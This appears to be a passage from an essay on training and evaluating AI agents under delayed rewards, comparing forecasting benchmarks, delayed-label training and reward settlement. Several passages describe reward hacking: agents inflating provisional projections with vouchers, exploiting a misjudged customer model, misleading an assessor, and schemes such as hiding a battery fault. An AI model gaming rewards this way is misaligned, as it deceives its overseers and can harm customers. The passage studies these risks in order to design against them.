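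Training on past events also lets answers leak from later questions to earlier ones. Once the model has learned who won an election, it can answer an earlier question about who won the primaries. Training on the questions in date order prevents this, but then the model always knows what happened just before each question and never practices forecasting far ahead. Turtel and colleagues' training period included a US presidential election, so their model may have earned some rewards by remembering outcomes. Their test scores aren't affected in the same way, because all the test questions came later.

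### Why an action can't be replayed

All of these tests work because a forecast usually doesn't change the event. *When Tomorrow Becomes Today* (2026), which trains systems to forecast series of numbers, states that the choice of forecast has no effect on the target, so every alternative forecast shares the same outcome. If an agent gives a probability of 0.30 today for an outcome in last year's election, the evaluator can score that answer as though the agent had given it at the time, and can use the same result to score any number of other agents.

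The company can test a profit projection on a past launch, but it can't test the lamp agent that way, because the agent's decisions change the result. Suppose a past launch priced the lamp at $40 and made $25,000. The company can give a new analyst the records up to day 30, ask for a projection, and compare it with the $25,000, because the projection doesn't affect what the launch made. But if a new agent would have charged $30, nobody knows how many people would have bought the lamp, whether a competitor would have responded, or how many customers would have come back.

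Records help when an earlier agent did the same thing. If the company had set prices at random, half at $30 and half at $40, it could judge the new agent's choice of $30 by the results of the $30 launches. But matches become rare as the number of decisions grows. With ten decisions and two random options for each, only one past launch in 1,024 would match the new agent on all ten. An agent that writes its own advertisements and emails will match no past launch.

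FutureSearch argues that the signal from its approach "cannot be contaminated". Tests that replay the past can be contaminated, as shown by the exclusion of Opus 4.7 from FutureSearch's own benchmark. FutureSearch also argues that its approach extends to other agents whose work takes a long time to grade, such as those that do research or market analysis. This holds for agents that produce judgments about the world, but not for those that act on it.

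*Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a frozen set of papers and asks them to predict outcomes such as which of four newer papers will be cited most or win an award. This can test how well an agent judges research that people have already done, but it can't test an agent that proposes its own project, because nobody has carried that project out. Ye and colleagues also call their benchmark only "semi-verifiable", because citations are an imperfect sign of a good idea.

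The lamp company can still replay old launches to choose the analyst whose projections were most accurate, and then use that analyst to score new agents. This test would not show how well the analyst would score an agent that has learned to mislead it, because the old launches contain no such agent.

### Holding rewards back and correcting them

An agent that acts therefore needs outcomes from its own actions, and some systems already delay or revise rewards to include them. *DynamAuction* (2026) is a simulated market where an agent bids for advertising space. The agent pays as soon as it wins an auction, but receives credit for a sale only at the first auction after the customer buys. It gets no credit for a sale after the last auction, so a deadline for settling rewards can distort them. In a version with immediate credit, a method that planned ahead for customers tiring of an advertisement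 kept its advantage, which suggests that delay was not the only difficulty.

Real advertising systems often can't wait to see whether a customer buys, so they label a click without a purchase as a failure, even though some of those customers buy later. *DMRL* (2026) reviews methods that correct these labels when the purchases arrive, or allow for how much time has passed since the click. For the lamp, this would mean not counting a launch as unprofitable in month three just because it hasn't yet earned back its advertising costs. Spotify's podcast system made a similar correction when it replaced early listening figures with 60-day results.

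Hotels know some of their revenue at booking and the rest only later. *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management* (2026) reports that changes and cancellations account for 20% to 40% of revenue and arrive up to 14 days after a booking. Its pricing agent counts the immediate revenue and uses a fixed model of customer behavior to estimate the rest, so it can learn without waiting. Because only the late part is projected, errors in the projection have a limited effect. But if the agent found a price that the customer model misjudged, it would keep receiving the mistaken reward unless someone checked the estimates against actual cancellations.

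A longer delay makes corrections harder. Suppose the lamp company starts a new group of launches every month, rewards each at day 30 and settles it at month twelve. By the time the first correction arrives, eleven groups have earned provisional rewards. If the agent learned in the first group that vouchers raise the projection, it has probably sent them in the other ten. The company can't take the reward back from a model as it could from an employee, so it has to train the model again on the stored attempts with corrected rewards and hope that this undoes the habit. Holding back the whole reward avoids the problem, but then the agent learns nothing from its launches for a year.

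Neither choice answers the objection behind MONA, that a real outcome can reward a harmful scheme, such as hiding the battery fault.

| | Settlement at resolution | Delayed-label training | Replay of past events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | A provisional score at day 30 and a correction at month twelve | The full wait for new events, none for past ones | Hours |
| Main cost | Storing every attempt and retraining when corrections arrive | Enough outcomes to average out luck | Saved web pages, leakage checks and thousands of dollars per full test |
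| Remaining room for exploitation | Inflated projections until the first correction, and harmful ways of raising real profit | Harmful ways of raising real profit, and leaked answers if the events are past | Leaked answers, gambling on linked questions and tuning to a fixed test |
| Fit to agents that act | Good if corrections arrive before a habit spreads | Good for delays of days, poor for a year because the model has changed | Poor for the agent, good for testing its assessor |
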